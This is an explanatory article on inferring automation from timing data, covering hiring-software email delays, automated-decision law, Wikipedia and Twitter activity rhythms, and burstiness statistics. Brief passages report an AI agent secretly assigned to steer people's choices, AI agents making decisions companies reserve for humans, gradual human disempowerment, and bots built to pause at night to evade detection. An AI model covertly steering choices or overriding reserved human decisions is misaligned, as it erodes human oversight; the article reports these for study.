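# Temporal activity patterns as evidence of automated operation

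## What timestamps record, and how a posting differs from a decision

Temporal activity patterns are regularities in the timing of actions, such as the hours when an account posts, the pauses between its edits, or the speed with which an office answers applications. People sleep, pause and work in bursts, but software doesn't have to, and researchers who look for automated accounts (bots) on sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia have developed timing signals based on that difference. Some people now apply the same reasoning to organizations, arguing from the timing of a company's messages that no person made the decisions behind them. All these arguments rest on timestamps, and a timestamp records when one step in a longer process happened.

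Someone who applies for a job on a Tuesday afternoon and is rejected by email shortly after midnight might naturally conclude that nobody was at work at that hour and that a program made the decision. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a suit against the hiring-software company Workday, a judge accepted an inference of this kind as plausible, on allegations that the court had to take as true. Whether the inference is correct in a given case depends on whether the decision was made at midnight or the email was only sent then.

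The email standard defines an email's Date field as the time at which the message's creator indicated that it was complete and ready for delivery, for instance by pressing "send" (quoted in a bug report about a mail server, arekm, 2016, *exim adds Date header with incorrect date for locally initiated email messages*). Bernstein's *Internet mail message header format* describes it as the moment when the sender authorized delivery, which may come long after the last change to the text and long before the message first travels between servers. The field therefore records when the sender authorized delivery, if the mail software fills it in correctly (the subject of the bug report). It does not record when anyone judged the application.

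Hiring software can send a rejection email many hours after the decision. Workday's *Steps*, a page of the company's administrator guide, explains how an employer can delay a rejection notice so that the candidate does not receive it right after applying. A one-day delay ends at midnight of the next day, and until then the candidate cannot see the outcome on the careers site either. The email would go out at midnight whether a recruiter rejected the applicant at three in the afternoon or a program did so within a second of the application.

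SAP's *Delayed Emails to Disqualified Candidates in Recruiting* describes a delay that the employer sets in hours. A job runs every 30 minutes and emails the candidates whose rejection is old enough. If a recruiter rejects someone at 4:10 p.m. under a ten-hour delay, the email goes out between 2:10 and 2:40 a.m. An outsider who knew the setting could subtract ten hours and recover the time of the decision to within half an hour, which Workday's midnight rule does not allow. The outsider still could not tell who decided, because the same delay covers rejections by hand, by automatic rule and through a programming interface. Until January 2025, rejections through that interface skipped the delay, and SAP's correction changed the timing of those emails without any change in how employers decided.

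### The chain from case to publication

The steps between the applicant and the email follow a sequence common to most organizations. A case arrives, a person or program decides it, and someone may then approve the decision. The organization records the result and at some point publishes it, which here means making it visible to an outside observer. On that Tuesday, the application might arrive at 3:12 p.m., a program might propose a rejection at 3:13, a recruiter might confirm it at 4:40, the system might record it in the same minute, and the email might follow at midnight. An investigator inside the company could read all five times, but the applicant has only the first and last.

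The response time, from the arrival of a case to the decision on it, is the interval of most interest. An outsider usually measures the longer time to publication, which also includes any approval and any wait under the release schedule, the rule that determines when a finished decision becomes visible to outsiders. Short intervals are therefore more informative than long ones. If a rejection arrives 40 seconds after the application, a person had at most 40 seconds to read the application. A rejection that arrives after three days could have come from a recruiter who deliberated until the last minute or from a program that finished at once.

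Some decisions are never visible to outsiders. In SAP's system, if a recruiter rejects a candidate and reverses the rejection before the delay ends, the system sends no email. If the recruiter instead changes the kind of rejection, the system sends the email for the new kind when the delay on the old one ends, so the email's timing depends on a decision the candidate never hears about.

### Who decides and who publishes

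Since deciding and publishing are separate steps, either a person or software can perform each of them.

| | A person publishes | Software publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | A recruiter reads an application, then writes and sends the refusal | A recruiter refuses in the afternoon and the system emails the candidate the next day |
| **Software decides** | A lender's program refuses credit and a shop assistant tells the customer | A bank's program sets a new credit limit and the banking app shows it at once |

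Timing misleads most when a person makes the decision and software sends it, or the reverse. Eddy's *How to schedule a rejection message*, an announcement from a maker of hiring software, describes a feature that lets a recruiter reject a candidate immediately and schedule the email for between six hours and four days later. The emails can look automated although a person made every decision. In the shop assistant's case, the pattern looks human because refusals reach customers only during opening hours, with a gap at lunch and none on public holidays, although the assistant has no say in any of them.

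Often a person approves what an automated system proposes. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. An HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, which the regulator counts as a decision with meaningful human involvement. Under the draft guidance, the person should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system and consider the relevant data, and must step in before the organization applies the decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because some decisions then go through unchecked.

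A signature can satisfy these conditions formally but not in substance. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. The figure does not show how often the same people would have chosen that option unaided, so it is more a warning about approval than a measure of the agent's influence. An approval timestamped 4:40 p.m. on a working day looks the same whether the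 recruiter weighed the application or just clicked.

Software that applies a fixed rule written by people is harder to classify. A shop decides which payment cards it accepts, and its terminal refuses the others. The ICO regards this as a human decision, made in advance, which the terminal only carries out. It contrasts the terminal with a lettings platform whose system makes the decision itself, by analyzing a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behavior and then allowing or blocking a lease. The US District Court for the Northern District of California drew a similar line between software that applies employers' criteria by rote and software that takes part in the decision. The difference is whether the system evaluates the person, and timestamps don't show this. The terminal and the lettings platform can both refuse someone within a second at three in the morning. In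 the ICO's view, designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its later decisions, so an organization cannot classify every program's output as a human decision just because people wrote the program.

### Why outsiders ask who decides

Several laws treat a decision differently if no person took part in it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The UK replaced its version of this article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Organizations that make significant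 decisions this way must generally inform the person affected, hear objections and provide human intervention on request. The Act sets a narrower test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Even an unused opportunity seems to be enough to keep a decision outside that definition. The European rule may also change. The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have altered Article 22, but an early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the alteration, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on a position for talks with the other EU institutions.

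A second reason comes from proposals to limit how much authority people hand to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans could lose influence over their societies without any sudden seizure of power, as competition gradually pushes institutions to replace human decision-makers with cheaper or better machines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces and concludes that preserving human authority, even in an adversary's military, may serve collective security better than unchecked autonomy. On that view, each state has an interest in whether humans or machines make the other side's decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in 2024 the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons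 Use at a Glance*. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn this principle into operational safeguards. For autonomous weapons in general, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a UN conference in November 2026 extended discussions to 2028 without committing to binding rules.

The same question arises about the management of AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues propose that these companies disclose which consequential decisions, such as the deployment of a new model, they reserve for people, and report every instance in which an AI agent made one anyway. To check whether the people who approve decisions still exercise judgment, they suggest planting flawed proposals and counting how many the staff override. This would test their judgment directly, but it requires the company's cooperation. Without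 it, an outsider may have little evidence beyond what an organization publishes and when.

### Events, random timing and the weight of evidence

An event is one recorded action with a timestamp, such as an edit, a post, a deletion or a rejection email. The inter-event interval is the time between two consecutive events from the same source. The usual standard for calling a set of intervals regular or irregular is the Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a constant average rate. Random here means that the time since the last event does not affect how soon the next one comes. In a Poisson process that averages λ events per hour, the probability that an interval lasts longer than t hours is e^(−λt).

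Such a process looks less even than most people expect. At six events per hour, the average interval is ten minutes, yet nearly 10% of the intervals are shorter than one minute and about 5% are longer than half an hour. Chance alone produces clusters and lulls that an observer could mistake for someone's working habits. A timer that fires every ten minutes produces neither, so it is more regular than the standard. Burstiness is the opposite departure from the standard, in which events cluster more tightly than they would by chance, with longer gaps between clusters.

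How strongly a departure from the standard supports a conclusion of automation depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of automated sources in the population. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the departure is if the source is automated than if it is human. Multiplying the odds from the base rate by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds that the source is automated.

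Suppose, using invented numbers for the rejection email, that software decided 200 of 1,000 rejections and people decided the other 800, so the base rate for software is 20%. Suppose also that a quarter of the software's rejections go out between midnight and six in the morning, compared with 1% of the people's, which gives a night email a likelihood ratio of 25. Then 50 night emails come from software's decisions and 8 from people's, so the probability that software decided a given night rejection is 50 out of 58, or 86%. If software had decided only 20 of the 1,000, the likelihood ratio would still be 25, but the probability would be 34%.

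The figure of 1% assumes that the people who decide also press "send". If software instead releases 320 of the people's 800 rejections, at hours spread evenly over the day, about 80 of these go out at night, along with about 5 of the remaining 480. The likelihood ratio for the decision then falls from 25 to about 2.4, and at the original base rate of 20%, the probability that software decided a rejection sent at night is 37%. The hour is still strong evidence that software sent the email, because the likelihood ratio for sending remains 25. If every rejection went out in a single midnight release, the ratio for the decision would be 1, and the hour would give no evidence about who decided.

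Researchers developed the timing methods for single accounts, where the rival explanations are comparatively simple. Either one person, who needs sleep, operates the account, or a program does. An organization may have hundreds of people who work in shifts and act under one name, with software that publishes for them. A likelihood ratio measured on Twitter accounts therefore does not carry over to such organizations, and applying the methods there requires separate evidence. Someone would have to collect decisions known to be made by people and decisions known to be made by software, all from comparable organizations, and count how often each timing pattern occurs in each group.

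## Daily and weekly rhythms

A person who runs an account alone has to sleep, usually at about the same hours each day, so the account's activity follows a circadian rhythm. To see this rhythm, an analyst builds a daily profile by converting each timestamp to local time, counting the events in each of the 24 hours, and dividing each count by the total. Using shares instead of counts lets the analyst compare an account that posted 200 times with one that posted 50,000 times. A weekly profile works the same way with the seven days, or the 168 hours, of the week.

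Timestamps are hard to convert to local time when an account's time zone is unknown. Twitter supplied its timestamps in universal time (UTC), so a person in Singapore who posts from noon to midnight seems to post from 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. Tavares and Faisal (2013), in *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, collected 100 personal accounts, 100 accounts that large companies ran, and 100 bots. They shifted each tweet to the time zone that the user had specified and dropped the accounts without one. This removed 14 of the personal accounts but 33 of the bots, and the remaining bots may not have been typical. Using one time zone for every account avoids dropping any, but it places some accounts' nights at the wrong hours. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, converted all timestamps to US Eastern Time when they looked for AI agents that people might secretly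 control. In winter, this conversion would make a person in Singapore who posts between 1 p.m. and 9 p.m. seem to post between midnight and 8 a.m.

### Measuring the quiet hours

Hour entropy summarizes the profile in one number. If p_h is the share of events in hour h, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_h log₂ p_h. It is 0 if all events fall in the same hour of the day, 4 if they are spread evenly over 16 waking hours, and log₂ 24, or about 4.58, if they are spread evenly over all 24. Some researchers divide by this maximum, which puts the 16-hour day at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

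Entropy does not depend on the order of the hours. An account that is silent every third hour has the same entropy as one that is silent from midnight to eight, although only the second pattern looks like sleep. Entropy also tends to be lower when there are few events. Twenty events at random times average only about 3.6 bits, because many hours are empty by chance, so a machine with few events can score lower than a busy person who sleeps eight hours a night. Comparing the account with simulated random activity of the same size, rather than with the maximum of 4.58 bits, corrects for this.

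The chi-square test compares the count in each hour of the day with N/24, the count expected if N events were spread evenly. It squares the difference between each count and N/24, divides by N/24, and adds up the 24 results. If the events are independent and the source is equally active at all hours, the total averages 23 and exceeds about 35 one time in twenty. The usual rule of thumb is at least five expected events per hour, or 120 events in all.

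A high chi-square total shows that activity is uneven but not how uneven, since doubling every count doubles the total. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, obtained a total of 23,807 for posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, partly because they had some 20,000 posts. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) points out that people shouldn't be expected to post evenly across the day, because they sleep, work and study. An hourly profile that passes as even is therefore the suspicious one. The same paper warns that both entropy and chi-square change with the choice of bins, so one-hour and three-hour bins can lead to different verdicts.

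The third measure, the share of activity in the quietest hours, is the easiest to interpret. The analyst picks a window, such as midnight to 6 a.m., and calculates the share of events in it. A source that is equally active around the clock has, on average, 25% of its events there. If it produces 20 independent events, the probability that all of them fall outside the window is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An account with 20 events and none at night is therefore very unlikely to be a machine that runs evenly day and night.

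That figure holds only if the analyst chose the window before looking at the data. Often the account's time zone is unknown, so the analyst searches the whole day for the emptiest stretch. Twenty random events have about an 8% chance of leaving a gap of six hours or more somewhere on the clock, so a gap found this way is much weaker evidence. With 40 events the chance falls to 0.05%, so more data makes up for not knowing the time zone.

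The calculation also assumes that events are independent, and often they are not. If the 20 events are two bursts of ten, one on Monday afternoon and one on Thursday afternoon, there are effectively only two observations, and two independent events both fall outside a given six-hour window 56% of the time. Counting the nights on which an account was active is therefore safer than counting its night events. Weekly patterns have the same problem. Twenty independent events from a source with no weekly rhythm would all fall outside the weekend with probability (5/7)^20, or about 0.1%, but only if they come from several different weeks.

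### The editing day on 34 Wikipedias

An analyst needs to know what an ordinary human night looks like in activity data before judging whether one is missing. Yasseri, Sumi and Kertész (2012), in *Circadian Patterns of Wikipedia Editorial Activity*, measured this in 34 language editions of Wikipedia, each with between 3 million and 455 million edits. The sample included nearly all the editions with more than 100,000 articles, plus Simple English. The researchers assigned one time zone to each language, counted the edits by the hour and divided each count by the total.

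Thirty of the 34 curves have much the same shape. Activity is lowest at around 6 a.m., climbs quickly until noon, rises slightly further until about 9 p.m. and then falls through the night. Twitter activity looks similar, and *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* found a peak at around 8 p.m. after converting to local time. Because the low point comes at the end of the night, a window from 2 to 7 a.m. captures the human lull better than one that begins at 10 p.m.

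The four exceptions are the Spanish, Portuguese, English and Simple English editions. The Spanish and Portuguese curves run a little late. Yasseri and colleagues attribute this to clocks in Spain and Portugal that are ahead of the sun, to editors in Latin America and perhaps to local habits. The two English editions have editors on several continents, so some are awake while others sleep.

To measure this flattening, the authors define sleep depth as the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve, apparently in percentage points of the day's edits. It ranges from 5.6 for Italian, whose speakers mostly live in one time zone, to 2.7 for English and 2.3 for Simple English. They then reversed the reasoning and used the shape of the curve to estimate where editors live. They averaged the ten editions with the deepest nights into a standard curve, S(t), which stands for a community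 that sleeps at the same time. They modeled each widely spread edition as a weighted sum of copies of this curve, shifted to different time zones:

A(t) = Σ w_i S(t − Δτ_i)

Here A(t) is the edition's actual profile, Δτ_i is the shift for region i, and the weight w_i is that region's share of the edits. Three to six copies often gave a close fit. The English edition needed five, and the authors were surprised that only about half of its edits seemed to come from North America.

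The estimate assumes that editors everywhere keep the same hours, but Yasseri and colleagues found that editors of several Asian editions are more active in the evening and at night than the average, which they partly relate to long working hours. The method also cannot separate neighboring time zones. The fit for English gave Central European time three times the weight of Western European time, a distinction that Yasseri and colleagues say the method cannot justify. The estimates mostly agreed with the locations of unregistered editors, whose IP addresses are public, where those editors made a large share of the edits, but diverged where they made a small share.

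Bots may also have flattened some of these curves. The Vietnamese edition has a sleep depth of 2.7, the same as the English edition, although Vietnam has a single time zone. Editors abroad could explain this, but so could bots that edit through the night. Yasseri and colleagues counted every edit and describe no step for removing bot edits, although they excluded two editions partly because bots had generated many of the articles.

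Villamil Carrillo and Gandica (2026), in *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages*, tried to remove bots. They studied eleven editions over roughly 2001 to 2010, converted each to the local time of a capital city, including summer time, and discarded every account with "bot" in its name. This filter misses bots with other names and may remove human editors whose names contain those letters. The Vietnamese edition has three pronounced daily peaks, at about 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. This is consistent with bots having blurred the earlier curve, but the two studies cover different years and different sets of articles, so the comparison doesn't settle whether they did.

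Their other results show how much human rhythms vary. Japanese editors peak once a day, at 9 or 10 p.m., throughout the week. Spanish editors peak at 8 p.m. on weekdays and 6 p.m. at weekends. The German and French communities keep almost identical hours, although they favor different subjects. These results also show the late Spanish and Portuguese activity curves.

Weekly rhythms vary even more. Yasseri and colleagues found that the English, German, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian Wikipedia editions are busiest on working days, while the Polish, Dutch, Korean and Japanese editions are busiest at weekends. Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Finnish editors do little on Saturdays. In the Arabic and Persian editions, Friday counts as part of the weekend. Villamil Carrillo and Gandica add that the French edition is busiest on Sundays. An account that is as active on Sunday as on Tuesday is therefore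 not unusual among volunteers, and the lack of a weekend break is much weaker evidence of automation than the lack of a nightly one.

These curves are averages over many people, and one person's activity can differ greatly from them. *Early morning hour and evening usage habits increase misinformation-spread* sorted Italian Twitter users by their daily activity and found three distinct patterns, plus a fourth group who posted too rarely to classify. German users fell into the same patterns. A fixed window from midnight to 6 a.m. would suit only some of these users, which is a reason to look for each account's own quiet period, even though this requires more events.

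### Bots with a quiet night

Studies give a mixed picture of when bots are active. Bots that ran around the clock would have flat profiles, which the measures above would find easily. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (Oentaryo, Murdopo and colleagues, 2016) studied Twitter accounts that gave Singapore as their location, so the whole sample shares one time zone if the stated locations are true. Four volunteers labeled 1,024 accounts as human and 589 as bots, and divided the bots by purpose. Consumption bots collect material such as weather updates or horoscopes for personal use, broadcast bots send out news or job openings, and spam bots push unwanted or malicious content.

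People in the sample seldom tweeted between 2 and 7 a.m. and were busiest between 8 p.m. and midnight. Consumption bots were more active than people from 3 to 7 a.m. and less active from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. Broadcast bots were least active in the early hours of the morning, according to the study because an organization that wants an audience posts when the audience is awake. Only the 105 spam bots were active at all hours and on all days. A test that flagged accounts for being active at night would have caught the spam bots and probably many of the consumption bots, but missed the broadcast bots, the kind an organization is most likely to run. The volunteers who labeled the accounts judged them partly by how they posted, so the labels may slightly exaggerate the differences.

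*BotShape* (Wu, Ye and Mou, 2023) reports a sharper contrast in a public collection of Twitter accounts with 4,912 social bots and 1,083 genuine users who had tweeted. The genuine users peaked at 5 a.m. and were quietest at around 11 a.m., while the bots peaked at 5 p.m. and were quietest at 6 a.m. From midnight to 9 a.m. the two curves ran in nearly opposite directions, which Wu, Ye and Mou interpret as a difference in behavior between people and bots.

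But people don't do most of their tweeting at 5 a.m. Wu and colleagues describe no conversion to local time, and if they left the timestamps in UTC, time zones would explain the result. People on Wikipedia are most active at around 9 p.m. and least active at around 6 a.m. Moving the genuine users' peak from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. requires setting the clock back eight hours, and moving their low point from 11 a.m. to 6 a.m. requires setting it back five. Those are the winter offsets of the US Pacific and Eastern time zones. The bots' low point is already at 6 a.m., and their peak would have to move four hours later, which points to somewhere in or near Europe.

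The origin of some of the bots supports this. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) describes 991 of the spambots as accounts that retweeted a candidate in the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. Another 464 advertised products on Amazon. It is less clear where the operators of the others lived, but time zones probably explain much of the contrast. If so, both groups are less active during their local night, and a classifier trained on these profiles may have learned to distinguish Americans from Italians instead of humans from bots.

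Some bots are programmed to pause at night so that they look human. *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014) describes 120 bots that researchers built to see which would gain followers. All of them stopped between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. Pacific time to imitate people's downtime, and during the day they acted at random intervals of up to one or two hours. *Exploring the construction and infiltration strategies of social bots in sina microblog* describes 96 bots on a Chinese service that paused from midnight to 8 a.m. for the same reason. Programming such a pause takes only a line or two of code, and it defeats every measure in this section.

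### Inherited rhythm

Software can also be inactive at night without being programmed to be. If people's requests trigger its actions, the actions stop when those people go to bed. Its activity then follows their daily rhythm, even though no person performs or reviews the actions.

The clearest measurements come from Akamai, which carries web traffic for other businesses and sells protection against bots. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, used Akamai's data to compare fetchers, which retrieve a page when a user's question to an AI assistant requires it, with crawlers, which collect pages for model training or search indexes regardless of user requests. The fetchers for ChatGPT and Perplexity had a strong daily cycle, with a trough that mostly fell during each region's night, although the Asia-Pacific region fitted this pattern less well. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had no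 visible daily cycle, only small spikes and dips that Lester compares to a cluster of computers restarting.

All of this traffic is automated, so a drop at night helps distinguish software that people trigger from software that runs by itself. The exception is Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, which is supposed to respond to users as the others do but showed no daily cycle. Lester takes this as a sign that users drive it less directly. Requests from several time zones may instead have passed through the same region and hidden each other's daily cycles. The post consists of charts from one company's network and gives no figure for the size of the cycles, so it shows that automated traffic can inherit a daily rhythm from its users, but not how common this is.

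Requests to services that run AI models also follow daily and weekly cycles. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that requests are fewest at 6 to 8 a.m. and most numerous at 3 to 4 p.m. The morning trough comes at nearly the same time as on Wikipedia. The number of active users recovers between 9 and 11 p.m. without a matching rise in requests. Weekdays have sharper peaks than weekends, and the authors attribute much of this difference to batch jobs and automated workflows. Automated activity can therefore follow a weekly cycle as well as a daily one, because the businesses that use the software do. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), daily and weekly cycles persisted through a year of requests, while the volume and the mix of models changed.

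The daily pattern a program inherits from its users can be quite detailed. In *Curious Rhythms*, Piccardi, Gerlach and West (2024) studied billions of page requests to English Wikipedia, corrected for time zone. After they removed the overall day-night cycle, individual articles still had distinct daily patterns, with some read more in the evening and others during working hours. A program that answered readers' questions on one of these subjects would probably show that subject's pattern too.

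Where people work alongside an AI tool, its output also follows their hours. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37% of the code changes containing AI-written code fell outside working hours, only slightly more than for code that people wrote themselves. By contrast, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) quotes an AI agent's post about a routine that runs at 3 a.m. while the agent's owner sleeps.

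The timing of decisions can inherit a daily rhythm from the people who request them. Suppose that a program rejects each job application within a second of its arrival and the employer sends the rejection without delay. Few people apply at four in the morning, so few rejections go out then, and the employer's record shows a nightly lull although no employee took part. An investigator would have to compare the times of the decisions with the times the applications arrived to find out whether the lull reflects the staff's working hours or only the applicants' habits.

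### Evidence in each direction

The lack of a nightly pause in an account's activity is evidence that software produced at least some of its events, because one person cannot act at all hours for weeks, but it is not conclusive. *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* found that users with signs of depression were more active at night, probably because of insomnia. A traveler's sleeping hours shift with time zones, and several people sharing an account, or staff on shifts, can cover all 24 hours. Most of these explanations weaken as the record gets longer. An insomniac still sleeps at some point, so for a single person the best sign of automation is many consecutive days without a long pause, rather than a high share of night events over a month.

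A quiet night is weak evidence that a person runs an account, because broadcast bots, fetchers and bots that imitate people can all have one. Activity through the night is stronger evidence of automation. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of all accounts are automated, and that 40% of automated accounts are active through the night, compared with 2% of accounts that belong to one person. Activity through the night then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of automation from 20% to 83%. A quiet night has a likelihood ratio of 60/98, or about 0.6, and lowers the probability only to 13%.

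These results depend on how much of the software runs without a person to trigger it. If only 10% of automated accounts ran through the night, because most of them responded to users or followed a posting schedule, activity through the night would raise the probability that an account is automated from 20% to 56%, and a quiet night would lower it to 19%.

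## Gaps between actions: bursts, memory and sessions

A program that posts every ten minutes from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. is inactive overnight, so a test based on daily rhythm would probably classify it as human. Its intervals would still show that it is automated, because people don't post exactly ten minutes apart all day. Interval-based methods ignore the time of day and measure the variation and order of the gaps between events. Bot detectors and studies of AI agents both use these methods.

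### Measuring regularity

The coefficient of variation (CoV), written r, is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean puts a source that acts every minute on the same footing as one that acts every day. A perfect clock has an r of 0. A Poisson process has an r of 1, because the standard deviation of its intervals equals their mean. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, converted r into a measure of burstiness with a fixed range:

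B = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

B is −1 when all intervals are equal and 0 for a Poisson process, and it approaches 1 as the intervals become extremely uneven. B depends only on r, so it adds no information beyond it, but its fixed range makes values easier to compare.

Suppose a timer and a person each produce nine posts in 80 minutes. The timer triggers a post every ten minutes, but network delays shift some posts slightly. The person posts in two bursts and comes back later for a final post.

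| Source | Intervals (minutes) | Mean | Standard deviation | r | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10, 10, 9, 11 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.87 |
| Person | 1, 2, 1, 40, 2, 1, 3, 30 | 10 | 14.7 | 1.47 | 0.19 |

The two sources have the same average rate, and only the spread of the intervals distinguishes them. A single long gap can greatly increase that spread. The program that posts from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. has 96 intervals of ten minutes each day and one of eight hours. Its r is 3.2 and its B is 0.52, so on this measure the program is burstier than the person in the table. If the analyst leaves out the overnight gaps, B drops to −1. A value of B calculated over several days therefore means little until the analyst has looked at the longest gaps.

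A B of 0 is also ambiguous. Goh and Barabási point out that intervals can have a standard deviation equal to their mean without following a Poisson process. A source that mixes a regular timer with occasional long pauses can have a B near 0 by coincidence.

### Short records

The person's B of 0.19 seems low for someone who posts in such obvious bursts because eight intervals cannot produce a high value. With n intervals, the spacing is most uneven when one interval takes up all of the time and the others have zero length. The standard deviation is then √(n − 1) times the mean, so r can never exceed √(n − 1). However long the person pauses, four intervals can produce an r of at most 1.73 and a B of at most 0.27, and eight can produce a B of at most 0.45.

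Random activity shifts too. In a short record, the typical r of a Poisson process is √((n − 1)/(n + 1)), which is less than 1. With four intervals it is 0.77, giving a B of −0.13, so a random source looks slightly regular. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, derived a corrected measure that has the same three reference points at every sample size:

B_n = (√(n + 1) · r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) · r + √(n − 1))

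The corrected burstiness equals −1 for perfectly regular intervals, 0 for the typical r of a random source, and 1 for the most uneven arrangement that n intervals allow. For the person in the table, n is 8 and r is 1.47, so √(n + 1) is 3 and √(n − 1) is 2.65. The corrected burstiness is therefore (3 × 1.47 − 2.65) / (1.47 + 2.65) = 1.76 / 4.12 = 0.43, compared with 0.19 before the correction.

Kim and Jo tested the correction on about 698 million tweets that some 5.5 million accounts in the United States posted in a year. The original B had a visible ceiling for accounts with few tweets, and the corrected measure removed it. Most accounts post rarely, so an analyst who looks for bots by comparing uncorrected values could mistake an account's low activity for regularity.

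The correction removes a bias but not random variation. Random sequences of eight intervals often give corrected values between about −0.3 and 0.2. Kim and Jo left estimating this error to future work, so an analyst who needs an estimate has to simulate random sequences of the same length and measure how much their corrected values vary.

### The order of the gaps

Neither r nor B depends on the order of the intervals. Sorted by length, the person's eight intervals become 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 30, 40. The burstiness is still 0.19, but the activity now consists of one long burst that dies away. To capture the difference, Goh and Barabási define a memory coefficient, M, as the correlation between each interval and the next. For N intervals τ₁ to τ_N,

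M = [1/(N − 1)] Σ (τ_i − m₁)(τ_{i+1} − m₂) / (σ₁σ₂)

where the sum runs over the N − 1 pairs of neighboring intervals. The mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁ leave out the last interval, and m₂ and σ₂ leave out the first. M is positive if short intervals tend to follow short ones and long intervals tend to follow long ones. It is negative if they alternate. In the original order the person's M is about −0.24, because a short interval follows the 40-minute pause. In the sorted order it is about 0.80.

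Goh and Barabási found a high burstiness (B) and a memory (M) close to 0 in human activity such as emails, library loans, print jobs and phone calls. The intervals between actions varied widely, but the length of one was a poor predictor of the next. Goh and Barabási had not expected so little memory, and researchers already disagreed about why people's intervals vary so much.

### Why people act in bursts

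In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási (2005) studied the emails of several thousand users. The intervals between one user's emails roughly followed a power law in which the probability of an interval τ is proportional to 1/τ. Under this law, an interval between 1 and 10 minutes is as likely as one between 10 and 100 minutes, or between 100 and 1,000. In a Poisson process with an average interval of 10 minutes, only about one interval in 22,000 would exceed 100 minutes.

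Barabási attributes the long intervals to how people choose what to do next. In his model, a person keeps a list of tasks, each with a random priority. At every step, the person does the highest-priority task and adds a new one to the list. High-priority tasks are done almost at once, while a low-priority one waits as long as higher-priority tasks keep arriving. The waiting times follow the 1/τ law, even if the list holds only two tasks. Long waits become exponentially rare if the person instead picks tasks at random, or takes them in order of arrival and no single task can take extremely long. Barabási associates both rules with service counters and computers.

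The model describes how long a task waits, which for an office would be the response time, but it does not directly describe the intervals between events. Barabási argues that uneven waits cause the uneven intervals, and shows that the same user's email reply times also followed the 1/τ law. But a reply can be late because the user had not yet seen the message. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, distinguish the time since an email arrived from the time since the user first saw it. Only the second is time spent on the user's list of priorities, and a log of sent and received emails does not contain it.

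*Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* disputed Barabási's account and concluded that the description of email timing was still an open problem. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, then proposed a model without priorities. People start a bout of emailing at random moments, but at a rate that rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week:

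ρ(t) = N_w p_d(t) p_w(t)

Here N_w is the average number of bouts per week, and p_d and p_w describe how their starting times are spread over the day and the week. Each bout starts a cascade of further emails at a faster, constant rate, since someone who has opened the email program can easily write another message. The long intervals between emails come from nights and weekends, and the short ones from the cascades.

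People who write emails at work send many of them roughly a day after the last one, so the cyclic model predicts more intervals of 16 to 32 hours than a power law does. Malmgren and colleagues found this excess in 83 days of email records from a European university. They then tested both models on 394 accounts with enough emails. At the 5% level, they rejected a power law with a cutoff for 344 accounts and the cyclic model for one.

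This is strong evidence against a simple power law, but weaker evidence for the cyclic model. Malmgren and colleagues fitted the daily and weekly curves and the cascade sizes to each user's own data, which makes the model very flexible. Even a correct model should fail a test at the 5% level for about 20 of 394 users, so a single failure suggests that the test was lenient. The model also assumes that cascades occur without explaining why people carry on once they have started.

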